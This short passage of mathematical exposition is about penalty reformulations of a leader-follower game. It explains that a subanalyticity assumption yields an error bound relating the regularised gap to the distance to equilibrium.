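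With a finite penalty, the followers in the new game may be slightly out of equilibrium. To relate the new game's equilibria to those of the original, the proof assumes that the payoffs and strategy sets are globally subanalytic, which is a broad class. This gives an error bound: the regularised gap is at least a constant times some power of the distance to the set where it is smallest.
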